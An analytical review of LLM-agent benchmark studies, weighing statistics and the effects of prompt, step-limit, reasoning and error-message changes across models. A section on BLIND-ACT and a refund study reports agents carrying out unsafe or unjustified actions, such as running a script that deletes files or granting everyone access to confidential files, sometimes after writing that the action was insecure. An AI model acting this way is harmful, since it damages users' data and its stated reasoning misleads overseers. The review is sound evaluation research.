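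The ranking of the small models also depends on the test. On AgentFloor, Ministral 8B scores almost 15 points above Qwen3-8B, with gpt-oss-20b in between. On BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B and even Qwen3-4B did better overall than Ministral 8B and gpt-oss-20b, largely because they were stronger in multi-turn conversations.

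### Why 125 runs may count as 25

The paper calculates its intervals as if every run were a separate piece of evidence. The published scores suggest that this overstates the evidence. Excluding scores of 0% and 100%, 67 of the 78 tier scores for open models are multiples of 4%. If the 125 runs in each tier were independent, only about one score in five would be a multiple of 4%.

The most likely explanation is that the runs came in groups of five repeats, each group making up 4% of the 125 runs, and that repeats of the same task and wording almost always ended the same way. Low randomness in the models' output would make the repeats agree like this. If so, the 125 runs contain about as much information as 25, and the true intervals are roughly 2.2 times (the square root of five) as wide as the published ones.

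This affects the paper's practical advice, which is to use the smallest model whose interval lies wholly above a target success rate. For two-tool tasks and a target of 70%, the paper recommends Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 80% with an interval of 73% to 86%. With 25 independent results, the interval would run from about 59% to 93%, and the model would no longer qualify.

Even the wider intervals cover only chance differences between wordings and runs of the same tasks. They don't account for the choice of tasks, and each tier has only five. A model that always solves one of the five and never solves the others scores 20%. Adding one similar task to the tier would change that score to 17% if the model always failed it, or to 33% if the model always solved it.

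Because its repeated runs were nearly identical, AgentFloor also provides little evidence about consistency. It compares average success, and the same models might vary much more between runs if they were run with more randomness.

### Same score, different failures

GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B had the same overall score but failed at long planning in very different ways. The table shows how their runs in that tier ended. The GPT-5 figures don't quite add up to 100% because of rounding.

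| How the run ended | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 10% | 0% |
| Stopped early | 39% | 23% |
| Planned but did not act | 24% | 0% |
| Ran out of steps | 8% | 41% |
| Invented a tool name | 0% | 36% |
| Other | 18% | 0% |

GPT-5 usually stopped before finishing, with steps left, or described what it would do without doing it. Gemma mostly kept going until it hit the step limit, or called tools that did not exist. An instruction to keep working therefore seems worth trying on GPT-5 but unlikely to help in many of Gemma's runs.

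Other benchmarks show a similar contrast between strong and weak models. In *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual agent benchmark, wrong output was the most common failure among stronger models. Running out of steps became more common as performance fell, accounting for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that stronger models tended to leave out necessary tool calls, while weaker ones more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call.

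*GuardianAgentBench* also tested whether such failure profiles depend on the model or on the software around it. For a given model, the share of each failure type varied by less than 2 to 3 points across three agent frameworks. That supports Karmakar and Chatterjee's use of failure profiles to choose fixes, at least when the frameworks are fairly similar. A much stricter step limit or a mismatched tool format could still change a profile completely.

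The AgentFloor profiles come from only five tasks, and every GPT-5 run that ran out of steps was on the same one. That task, labeled E1, asks the agent to choose a bundle of items to procure. It takes about eight tool calls, and the ten-step limit leaves room for about two wasted steps. Whether a benchmark shows GPT-5 running out of steps therefore depends on whether it includes a task like E1.

### What the four fixes did

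The team tried four changes, each on a different set of models and tasks. The table shows how much each one changed the success rate, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to submit the answer | Ministral 3 8B | E1 only | +100 (0/5 to 5/5) |
| Told to submit the answer | Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-32B (reasoning off), GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | E1 only | 0 (0/5 for each) |
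| Step limit doubled | GPT-5 | Long planning | +4 (−7 to +16) |
| Reasoning switched off | Qwen3-8B | Two tools in sequence | −9 (−16 to −2) |
| Reasoning switched off | Qwen3-14B | Two tools in sequence | −12 (−18 to −6) |
| Reasoning switched off | Qwen3-32B | Two tools in sequence | +12 (+6 to +18) |
| Told to plan first | Gemma 4 26B | Overall | −5 (−9 to −1) |
| Told to plan first | Qwen3-32B (reasoning off) | Overall | −6 |
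| Told to plan first | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Overall | −14 (−19 to −10) |
| Told to plan first | Ministral 3 8B | Overall | −33 (−39 to −27) |

### Telling the agent to submit

The instruction to call submit_decision had the largest effect. Ministral 8B had been making the right tool calls on E1 but writing its decision as ordinary text. With the instruction, it submitted the decision every time. The other four models failed before they had a decision to submit, so the instruction could not help them, as the stage model of a task predicts.

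The runs are more convincing than the statistics here. They show a correct chain of calls with only the submission missing, which is a good explanation for why the instruction worked. The published interval, +100 to +100, is an artifact of how the team calculated it. They repeatedly resampled the observed runs, and resampling five failures and five successes always gives the same result. If repeats nearly always ended the same way, the five successes may also be little more evidence than one.

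The zeros for the other models are weak evidence for the same reason. Even with independent runs, an agent with a 30% chance of success would fail all five about 17% of the time. The instruction also applied to only one of the 30 tasks, so solving that task every time would add just 3.3 points to a model's overall score.

Frontier models also miss last steps. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply conflicting information. Even the frontier models failed more than 58% of the closing actions, often because they didn't release a lock on a shared file or hand the task over. A reminder might help there too, but only in runs where the agent had done the earlier work correctly. Claude Opus 5 passed about 25% of these tasks in full and GPT-6 Astra about 29%, so closing actions were far from their only problem.

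There is better evidence that the effect of an instruction varies between models. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* ranked five wordings by how often they led each of six models to call a tool. Agreement between the six rankings was at most 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. No wording was bad for every model. The study measured tool calls rather than success, but Ministral's problem was a missing tool call.

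### Doubling the step limit

AgentFloor doubled GPT-5's step limit on the ten tasks in the two hardest tiers. Only E1 improved, from one success in nine runs to four in nine. On the other nine tasks, GPT-5 stopped for some other reason before using any of the extra steps.

The E1 result is suggestive at best. The published interval for the 33-point gain runs from 0 to 67, and by Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. The 4-point gain across the whole long-planning tier is consistent with GPT-5's failure profile, which limits the possible gain to 8 points.

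Karmakar and Chatterjee present a longer step limit as a fix that works for GPT-5 but would not work for Gemma, which they expect would use the extra steps to invent more tools. They may be right, since Gemma also made up tool names in a third of its runs, but they appear to have tested the fix only on GPT-5. Gemma had the most to gain from a longer limit. It ran out of steps in 41% of its long-planning runs, so it could have gained at most 41 points.

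Results from other benchmarks suggest that the answer depends heavily on how tight the limit is. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research tasks using text and images, raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls consistently helped the evaluated models, but raising it again to 15 added almost nothing. When the limit is too low for the work, every model is likely to benefit from a higher one.

The benefit varies more at higher step limits. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) doubled the limit from 15 to 30 steps on WebShop, a simulated online store. gpt-oss-20b improved modestly, Qwen2.5-32B barely changed, and Qwen2.5-7B remained well ahead of both, another case of a smaller model beating a larger one in its own family. Because several models received the same change, this comparison comes closer to testing specificity than AgentFloor's step-limit results do.

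A strong model can also need the extra steps. In *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 86 of 200 tasks within 100 steps and 153 within 200 steps. So although a longer limit made no difference for GPT-5 on most AgentFloor tasks, that is not evidence that capable models in general have enough steps.

A longer step limit also doesn't help an agent that doesn't understand the problem. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 puzzles in which an agent must work out how a compiled program behaves and recover a hidden text from it. On hard puzzles, agents usually recovered the program's structure but failed to work out what a valid input had to satisfy. More budget, encouragement to persist and more reasoning each fixed few of the failures. When a run ends at the step limit, a lack of steps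 may therefore not be why it failed.

### Switching reasoning off

Switching off reasoning mode was the only change in AgentFloor that seemed to help one model and harm others. On two-tool tasks, it raised Qwen3-32B's success rate by 12 points and lowered the rates of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B by 9 and 12 points. Success rates on the other task tiers barely changed.

The team infers from reading the runs that the smaller models need to reason to work out the sequence of calls, while the 32B model already knows it. On this explanation, the 32B model's reasoning only uses up its output limit, so it stops before finishing. Raising the limit with reasoning left on would test this. If the 32B model then did as well as it does without reasoning, the cause would be the output limit, and the result would not show that reasoning itself hurts large models.

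These differences are less certain than they look. If repeats matched, a 12-point change is a net change in three of 25 groups. The widened interval would then run from about −1 to +25 points for the 32B model, and the intervals for the other two models would also include zero. The team also chose this tier after seeing that it was the one where reasoning mattered, and with three models and several tiers to choose from, some differences of this size could arise by chance.

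Lai and colleagues ran each model on 600 tasks, which makes their results a useful comparison. Moving from low to high reasoning raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed from 13.8% to 20.8%. Claude Opus 5 rose from 23.5% to 25.2%, a gain about the size of the standard error on either score. So the stronger model again gained less from more reasoning, although unlike Qwen3-32B's, its score didn't fall. This is only a loose comparison with switching reasoning off, because both Claude models did some reasoning at every setting.

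### Planning before acting

The fourth change told agents to work in three phases: plan, carry out the plan and submit the result. The team had hoped this would keep agents from stopping early, whichever model they used, but all four models tested got worse.

Ministral 8B lost the most, 33 points. Its runs show that the change, which was intended to prevent agents from stopping early, caused this model to stop early in a new way. The instructions for the planning phase told it not to call any tools yet. It followed them, wrote a careful plan and an answer in prose, and never carried out the plan.

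The losses for Ministral 8B and Nemotron remain clear even after the intervals are widened to account for repeated runs. Gemma's 5-point loss does not, and the paper gives no interval for Qwen3-32B's 6-point loss. All four models scored worse, but the evidence of harm is strong only for Ministral 8B and Nemotron, the two smallest.

This result comes from one set of instructions, which asked the model to hold back from tools and then relied on it to start using them unprompted, so it doesn't show that planning is bad for agents. A harness could instead collect the plan in one message and send a second telling the agent to begin. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) also found that the handover from planning to execution is an important source of failure, and that the benefit of planning depends strongly on how the agent carries out the plan. No planning pattern was best across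 all the models and environments in that study.

### Are the fixes really model-specific?

Karmakar and Chatterjee write that each effective change "helped one model and was null on the others". Their own results don't quite match this. Switching reasoning off helped one model but harmed the other two, and the longer step limit was tested on only one model. The planning instructions made every tested model worse, so a change can affect all of them in the same direction.

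Only the instruction to submit shows the pattern Karmakar and Chatterjee describe, and the evidence for it is five runs per model on a single task. The explanation for it is sound and fits what other studies have found about wording, but it supports only the narrower claim that a fix helps when a model gets as far as the failure that the fix addresses. Two models that share this failure should both benefit. Karmakar and Chatterjee come close to saying this when they call the interventions "mechanism-specific". If they are right, a fix could help nearly all models when nearly all of them share the failure, as with the tight step limits in *EpiBench*.

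The broader claim is hard to judge because neither fix was tested on the model whose failures best matched it. GPT-5 stopped early or planned without acting in 63% of its long-planning runs, but it was not among the four models given the instructions meant to prevent stopping early. Gemma ran out of steps most often but was not given the longer step limit.

A stronger test would try every fix on every model with the same tasks, and would include a rerun with nothing changed. The team would predict each gain from the failure profiles beforehand. If Gemma gained nothing from a longer limit despite its 41% ceiling, that would be good evidence for their view of why it fails. The test would need far more than five tasks per tier, because it would compare effects, and the difference between two effects is harder to measure than either one alone.

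No independent team appears to have rerun AgentFloor, although the tasks, harness and data are public. A rerun with current models would be especially useful because GPT-5, the only frontier model with enough runs for a proper comparison, dates from August 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced it. GPT-5 may have stopped early because of something specific to its training. Karmakar and Chatterjee acknowledge a similar possibility in their limitations section, that early stopping reflects how models respond to the prompt and not a hard limit on what they can do.

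## Trials of changed instructions

AgentFloor's clearest success with an instruction comes from one task and five runs per model. KAMI, the benchmark of office tasks, includes a much larger trial. Two of its database tasks have a standard and a guided version, and most models attempted each version 240 times.

Roig wrote the guided versions after studying how Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B failed. Both models tended to guess the names of tables and columns instead of reading the schema, which lists them. They also assumed wrong values for the column "LOC_CD", which held each customer's region. Roig therefore added a sentence to the task ("Begin by examining the schema to find relevant columns, and then do your analysis") and renamed the column "REGION".

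### One database question

The simpler task is to count the orders above a certain amount that came from customers in one region. The Granite figures come from 30 attempts per version.

| Model | Standard version | Guided version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 3% | 87% | 83 points |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 20% | 100% | 80 points |
| Granite 4 Small (32B) | 43% | 100% | 57 points |
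| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 85% | 100% | 15 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | 97% | 100% | 3 points |

The average for all models in Roig's original study rose from 65% to 97.5%, and only Llama 3.1 8B still failed. Qwen3-4B trailed Maverick by 94 points on the standard version and by 13 on the guided one. Evidently, Qwen3-4B could write the query most of the time once it had been told which columns to use. On this task, small changes to the wording and labels closed most of its gap to Maverick, which has a hundred times as many total parameters.

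The added sentence may have helped less than it seems, and not only because the column was also renamed. The published task definitions show a third change, which Roig's account of the test omits. The standard version uses a different random threshold in each attempt, while the guided version always asks for orders above "20000.00". Roig suspects that models sometimes filter by order number instead of order amount because the random thresholds look odd. That mistake caused both of Maverick's failures among the 30 standard runs examined in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*. A round figure with two decimals looks like money, so it could have prevented the mistake even without the added sentence.

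### Six questions at once

In the harder task (Q502 in the standard version, Q602 in the guided one), the agent must give six figures from a similar database and get all six right. Roig made the same changes to the schema instruction and the column name but kept the thresholds random. He also added a rule that the agent should answer 0 if the database doesn't contain the requested company. Some models had treated an empty result as a sign that the query was faulty and changed it until it returned something.

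| Model | Total parameters (active) | Standard version | Guided version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671B (37B) | 52.9% | 87.5% | +34.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B (17B) | 48.3% | 43.3% | −5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 revision | 235B (22B) | 69.8% | 57.5% | −12.3 |
| Same model, stored in 8-bit numbers | 235B (22B) | 75.4% | 71.7% | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, original | 235B (22B) | 45.8% | 55.0% | +9.2 |
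| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 14B | 5.8% | 5.0% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 14B | 0.4% | 6.3% | +5.8 |

The average in the original study, which did not include DeepSeek V3.1, rose only from 19.5% to 24.4%. With 240 attempts per version and a success rate near 50%, a change of less than about 9 points could plausibly be due to chance. Maverick's loss could therefore be chance, and the original Qwen3-235B's gain is borderline. DeepSeek's gain is far too large to be chance, and so is the revised Qwen3-235B's loss, which Roig measured over a total of 480 attempts per version across two kinds of hardware.

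Neither size nor the starting score predicts the gain from the hints. DeepSeek and Maverick began within five points of each other and ended 44 points apart. The hints lowered the score of the better Qwen3-235B release and probably raised the score of the other, which left them almost level. Size cannot explain why they responded differently, because the two releases have the same number of parameters.

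### Why the hints helped DeepSeek and harmed Qwen

The hints were well suited to DeepSeek's failures in the standard version. With them, it almost never substituted a similarly named company for a missing one, and it stopped guessing at the schema. Most of the remaining failures involved order statuses that were missing from the database. The rule against substitution mentioned only companies, and DeepSeek apparently didn't apply it to other missing values.

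Some of DeepSeek's 34.6-point gain may come from the new column name, although *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* describes only the added text when it reports the gain. DeepSeek also tended to check which values the database used for order status but not for region, and "LOC_CD" was the region column.

The rule about missing companies fills a gap in the task description as much as it corrects the agent, because the standard description doesn't specify what to report when a company is missing. Outside a benchmark, such a rule could do harm, because an employee who misspelled a customer's name would get a 0 that looks like a real answer.

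Maverick's most common mistake in the standard version was guessing which values to filter by. An instruction to read the schema would not prevent that mistake, because a schema lists the columns but not the values in them.

Roig traced the harm in the revised Qwen3-235B to two changes in behavior. The model more often capitalized values that the task had given in lowercase, searching for "Active" instead of "active" and finding nothing. With the hints, it also never looked up the values stored in the database, whereas the standard version did so in 15 of 480 runs, and 14 of those lookups succeeded.

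The lost lookups occurred in only 3% of runs, so they can explain at most 3 of the 12 points. Roig reports that capitalization errors rose by 13 to 16%, which would be enough to explain the rest if he means percentage points. He blames the schema instruction, which he thinks led the model to follow database conventions instead of the literal text. His explanation is plausible, but the trial changed the instruction, the rule and the column name together. Adding them one at a time would show which was harmful, and might allow an operator to keep the helpful part.

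### Asking agents to consider the consequences

Roig's hints tell an agent what to do in a specific situation, but an operator could instead ask for better judgment in general. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tried this on agents that pursue a goal even when it is unsafe, impossible or self-contradictory. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a virtual Ubuntu desktop. In one, the user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. In another, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files.

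The team tried two additions to the system prompt. The "contextual" instruction told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and ethics. The "reflective" instruction also told it to pause before every step and review the situation and its earlier actions. A language model, o4-mini, then judged whether the agent had pursued the goal blindly and whether it had fully carried out the undesired action.

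| Model | Blind pursuit, default prompt | Undesired action completed, default prompt | Blind pursuit with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | Fell to 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | Smaller fall |
| Computer-Use-Preview (OpenAI) | 73.3% | 43.3% | Smaller fall |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | Fell to 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | Slight rise with the reflective instruction |
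| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | Smaller fall |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% | Smaller fall |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | Smaller fall |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | Smaller fall |

The reflective instruction generally worked better, though the two instructions did about equally well for the Claude models. The drops for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 are much too large to be due to chance, even with only 90 tasks. This is good evidence that one general instruction can help many models, and that fixes are not always specific to one model. The size of the benefit varied greatly.

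Even with the changed instructions, Claude Opus 4 pursued the goal blindly in about one task in five, and GPT-4.1 did so in more than two in five. In some runs, the instruction improved the agent's written reasoning but not its actions. Under the contextual instruction, o4-mini wrote that full access for everyone was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Under the reflective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition would not fit on a 54 GB disk, then tried to create it because the user had asked.

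This also makes the measure of blind pursuit a little suspect, because the judge reads the agent's reasoning and might be lenient toward an agent that discusses risks at length. Shayegani and colleagues found 94% agreement between the judge and human raters on 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1. The results for completed actions are more reassuring, since cautious words alone would not lower them. With the contextual instruction, the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4 completed the undesired action fell from 38.9% to 12.2%, and GPT-4.1's share fell from 54.1% to 31.1%.

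The two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, completed the fewest undesired actions under the default prompt, mostly because they lacked the skill to finish them. They pursued the goal blindly about as often as most of the other models. A more capable model with the same tendency would do more damage, so this kind of instruction can become more necessary as capability improves.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the team refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably provoked the behavior. Both measures also count only undesired behavior, so an agent that became too cautious and refused reasonable requests would look like a success.

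### Warning agents about missing evidence

A general warning had less effect in *From Evidence to Action*, where Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that take a consequential step, such as issuing a refund, before establishing that it is justified. In 43 cases, they made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent should have held back. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in the harness associated with its developer, still acted in about half of the cases.

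The team then tested several changes while keeping the record unavailable. One change added an explicit warning to the system prompt that missing evidence does not imply safety. For all three agents, the 95% interval for the warning's effect included or touched zero. The table shows how often the agents acted under two other changes.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
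| Record unavailable | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Agent also receives the relevant tool responses in one package | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Requester also claims someone checked the record and found it satisfactory | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

A trial of 43 cases can reliably detect only large drops. Qwen's drop of 10 cases with the package was distinguishable from zero, but the other two agents' drops of 5 and 6 were not. If between a fifth and a third of cases changed outcome in either direction, the true drop would have to be about 19 to 24 points for a trial of this size to detect it four times in five. A trial this small would usually miss a 10-point drop. The warning almost certainly didn't work as well as the requester's claim, which cut action by 23 to 40 points, but it could still have had a useful effect.

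The claim worked surprisingly well, given that it gave the agents a reason to go ahead. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with the evidence than to an absence of evidence. Another possible reason is that the claim drew attention to the specific missing record, whereas the warning left the agents to notice that it was missing. In 65 of the 66 runs in which agents acted without the record, they called the tool that should have supplied it, so an instruction to investigate more would probably not have stopped them. A rule that named the required record and forbade the refund without it might have, but the team did not test one.

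### When an instruction is worth adding

An instruction can only help if the model can do the rest of the task. With reasoning off, the schema instruction raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 20% to 100% on the single database question, but only from 0.4% to 6.3% on the set of six, where the model could still fail in many other ways.

Benkraouda and colleagues found a similar limit in much stronger models, where encouraging the agent to persist turned few failed runs into successes on puzzles about compiled programs. They also compared a plain prompt with three that organized the work differently. In ReAct, the agent alternates reasoning with actions. In Reflexion, it reflects on earlier attempts. The third prompt has it keep a ledger of hypotheses. The choice of model mattered most, and the effect of the prompt varied from model to model.

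The same study shows how hard it can be to turn a difference between good and bad runs into an instruction. In successful runs, agents moved on from analyzing the program to building a tool that would solve the puzzle, while in failed runs they went back over the analysis. The successful agents may have moved on because they understood the program. If so, telling agents to start building sooner would only make those that didn't understand it build the wrong thing.

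It also matters how many runs would have succeeded without the instruction, because those are the runs it can spoil. If b is the success rate beforehand, f the share of failures that the instruction fixes and h the share of successes that it breaks, then:

change in success rate = f(1 − b) − hb

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an instruction fixes half of an agent's failures and breaks a tenth of its successes. An agent with a 30% success rate would gain 32 percentage points, while one with a 90% success rate would lose 4. The instruction stops helping once the agent's success rate without it reaches about 83%. An operator who upgrades to a better model may therefore need to remove the instruction, even if it still fixes the same proportion of failures and breaks the same proportion of successes.

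f and h also depend on the model. The planning instruction in AgentFloor made many of Ministral 8B's successful runs fail because the model followed it too literally, and the hints in KAMI replaced a habit that had been working for the revised Qwen3-235B. KAMI can't separate f from h because it draws new random values for each attempt, so no standard run has an exact guided counterpart. BLIND-ACT and the warning trial can't measure h because they record only whether the agent avoided doing something wrong. An operator can estimate both by running the same tasks several times with and without the instruction, as long as the tasks include ordinary ones that the agent already handles well.

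## Trials of changed tools, error messages and warnings during a run

Besides giving a model a standing instruction that applies from the first step of a run, a harness can change what the model reads after a tool call fails, or interrupt a run that seems to be going wrong. Researchers have tried such changes on models ranging from 135 million parameters to hundreds of times that size.

### Why very small models repeat a failed call

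When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the conversation and ask the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this record makes very small models more likely to write the same call again.

The measurement needs no complete runs. Gumaan took a fixed point in a task and a call that would fail there, then computed how probable the model found that exact text, first without the failure in the conversation and then with it. The difference is the corrective gain:

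corrective gain = log P(failed call) before the failure − log P(failed call) after it

A positive gain means the record makes the model less likely to make the call, as the harness designer intended. Gumaan created the failing calls by altering correct ones in fixed ways, such as dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name, so that every model was given the same mistakes.

The gain was negative for all six models tested in a simulated office with twelve tools. The middle columns of the table show the failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls, one of which was correct. The last column shows how often a model would have repeated the failed call exactly if it always picked its most probable next token. Before the failure, that figure was 0% for every model.

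| Model | Parameters | Share before failure | Share after failure | Exact repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135M | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360M | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 5% | 48% | 27% |

The larger SmolLM2 models repeated themselves less than the smaller ones, but SmolLM2 was the only family here with more than one size. The largest SmolLM2 model still repeated itself more than the Qwen3 and Llama models, which were smaller.

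Copying explains most of the effect. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that didn't indicate whether the call had worked, the failed call became almost as probable as with the real message. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test, where three of the models repaired short programs, Python's error messages made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the effect of copying was many times larger.

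If copying is the cause, rewording the error message should do little. Gumaan tested this on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Shorter messages, more helpful messages and an instruction not to repeat failed calls all made little or no difference. Replacing the failed call in the conversation with a short description of the problem, for example that an argument had the wrong format, did help. A bare statement that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well. This remedy was also less effective in larger models, removing 91% of the effect in the smallest SmolLM2 model, 83% in the middle one and 69% in the largest.

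### Fewer repeats, but no more successes

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps for each.

| Change to the harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Failed call replaced by a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
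| Failed call blocked while the model writes | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Failed call deleted before retrying | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed call was by far the worst remedy. The model always output its most probable next token, so returning the conversation to its state before the bad call produced the same call again. With some randomness in the output, a retry could go differently.

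Blocking the bad call or replacing it with a description reduced repetition, but neither made the agent solve more tasks. In one run, the blocked model kept the bad call and added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. The model also wrote prose in 18% of its actions when it needed to call a tool, for example announcing that it had cancelled a meeting, and changing how the harness records failures cannot fix that.

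The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of successful tasks from 10 to 14. The published interval matches four tasks improving and none getting worse. If the direction of each change were random, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so this is weak evidence.

Gumaan tested no models above 1.7 billion parameters because the work ran on a laptop. A line fitted to the six models suggests that the problem would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan rightly declines to rely on the 38 billion estimate.

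The effect seems to have reversed well before then in larger models. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) took the same measurement on open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the record of a failed call made those models less likely to repeat it, although in about 12% of cases it made them more likely to. The average gain per token was 0.45 for models with 3 to 35 billion parameters and 0.52 for those with 27 to 70 billion, so extra size within this range seems to add little. The comparison is exploratory and uses different tasks, but it suggests that hiding failed calls is a fix for very small models.

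### The same failure, delivered differently

Models of 7 billion parameters and up often have the opposite problem and don't repeat a call when they should. Woo and colleagues showed each model a conversation in which one tool call had just failed, and recorded the model's next action. If the failure was temporary, such as a dropped connection, the model should repeat the call. If the error named a bad argument, it should correct the argument. If the service had refused access, it should stop and tell the user.

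The team varied guidance and placement. Guidance was a sentence matched to the kind of error, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed" for temporary failures. For placement, the harness either left the error in the tool's message or deleted the whole failed exchange and restated it as a note in the user's message. Each figure in the table is the share of correct next actions in 60 conversations.

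| Model | Temporary: error left in place | Temporary: guidance added | Temporary: note and guidance | Access refused: error left in place | Access refused: note only | Access refused: note and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
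| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Size made a clear difference within Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The 32B models made better use of guidance in the tool's message than the 7B and 8B models did. They also still stopped after a refusal when the message contained no guidance, which the smaller models often failed to do. But Qwen3.5-9B followed the guidance far more often than Qwen3-32B, an earlier-generation model more than three times its size.

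When given both a note and guidance, seven of the eight models were right every time. Because the guidance tells the model what to do, the trial measures whether a model follows advice in a particular place, not whether it can diagnose an error.

Llama-3.1-8B was the exception and kept calling the tool after a refusal, however the harness presented the error. Even the instruction "Do not call any tool again." had no effect in 60 conversations. When the harness kept the failed exchange and added a new user message after it, the model stopped calling the tool in 59 of 60 conversations.

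A second study, with 13 models, confirmed that this arrangement works for Llama models and showed that a fix can harm a model that already behaved well. With the original error message, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of refusals. When the harness deleted the exchange and added the note, it stopped after 2%. When the harness kept the exchange and put the note in a new user message, it stopped every time. Deletion caused harm even in this much larger Llama model, but a trial on Qwen models alone would have found it harmless.

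Models did better on average when the harness kept the exchange than when it deleted it, by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones. Almost all of this gain came from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Without them, the average difference was about zero, and Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with the exchange kept.

The new user message also helped in real coding sessions, where Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 points. It raised the share of correct next actions from about 21% to 56% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and from about 23% to 58% for Qwen3.6-27B.

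### From the next step to the whole task

A better next step doesn't always lead to a completed task. Woo and colleagues built the new-message arrangement into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures. The software had to recognize each kind of error from the error's text.

| Models | Kind of failure | Passed without the change | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
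| Three models, 7–8B | None | 61% | 60% |
| Three models, 7–8B | Temporary | 3% | 28% |
| Three models, 7–8B | Permanent | 48% | 51% |
| Two models, 32–70B | None | 83% | 86% |
| Two models, 32–70B | Temporary | 45% | 55% |
| Two models, 32–70B | Permanent | 51% | 62% |

The smaller models gained most on tasks with temporary failures because they almost never retried on their own. ToolMaze requires an agent to call the failed tool at least twice to pass those tasks, so advice to retry suits the test well. For permanent failures, a pass means only that the agent stopped. The change made no measurable difference at either model size on another benchmark, which scored the final result of 24 longer tasks.

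Even on ToolMaze, the software gave the right advice for only 30% of the errors, the wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest. When the team gave the agent advice based on the exact kind of failure, the agent scored 17 to 19 points higher than with the software's advice. The team put this advice in the tool's message, where advice had worked less well in the earlier studies. Knowing what went wrong therefore seems to matter more than where the explanation appears. That fits a trial by Ray and Goyal, cited by Woo and colleagues, in which feedback listing the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50.

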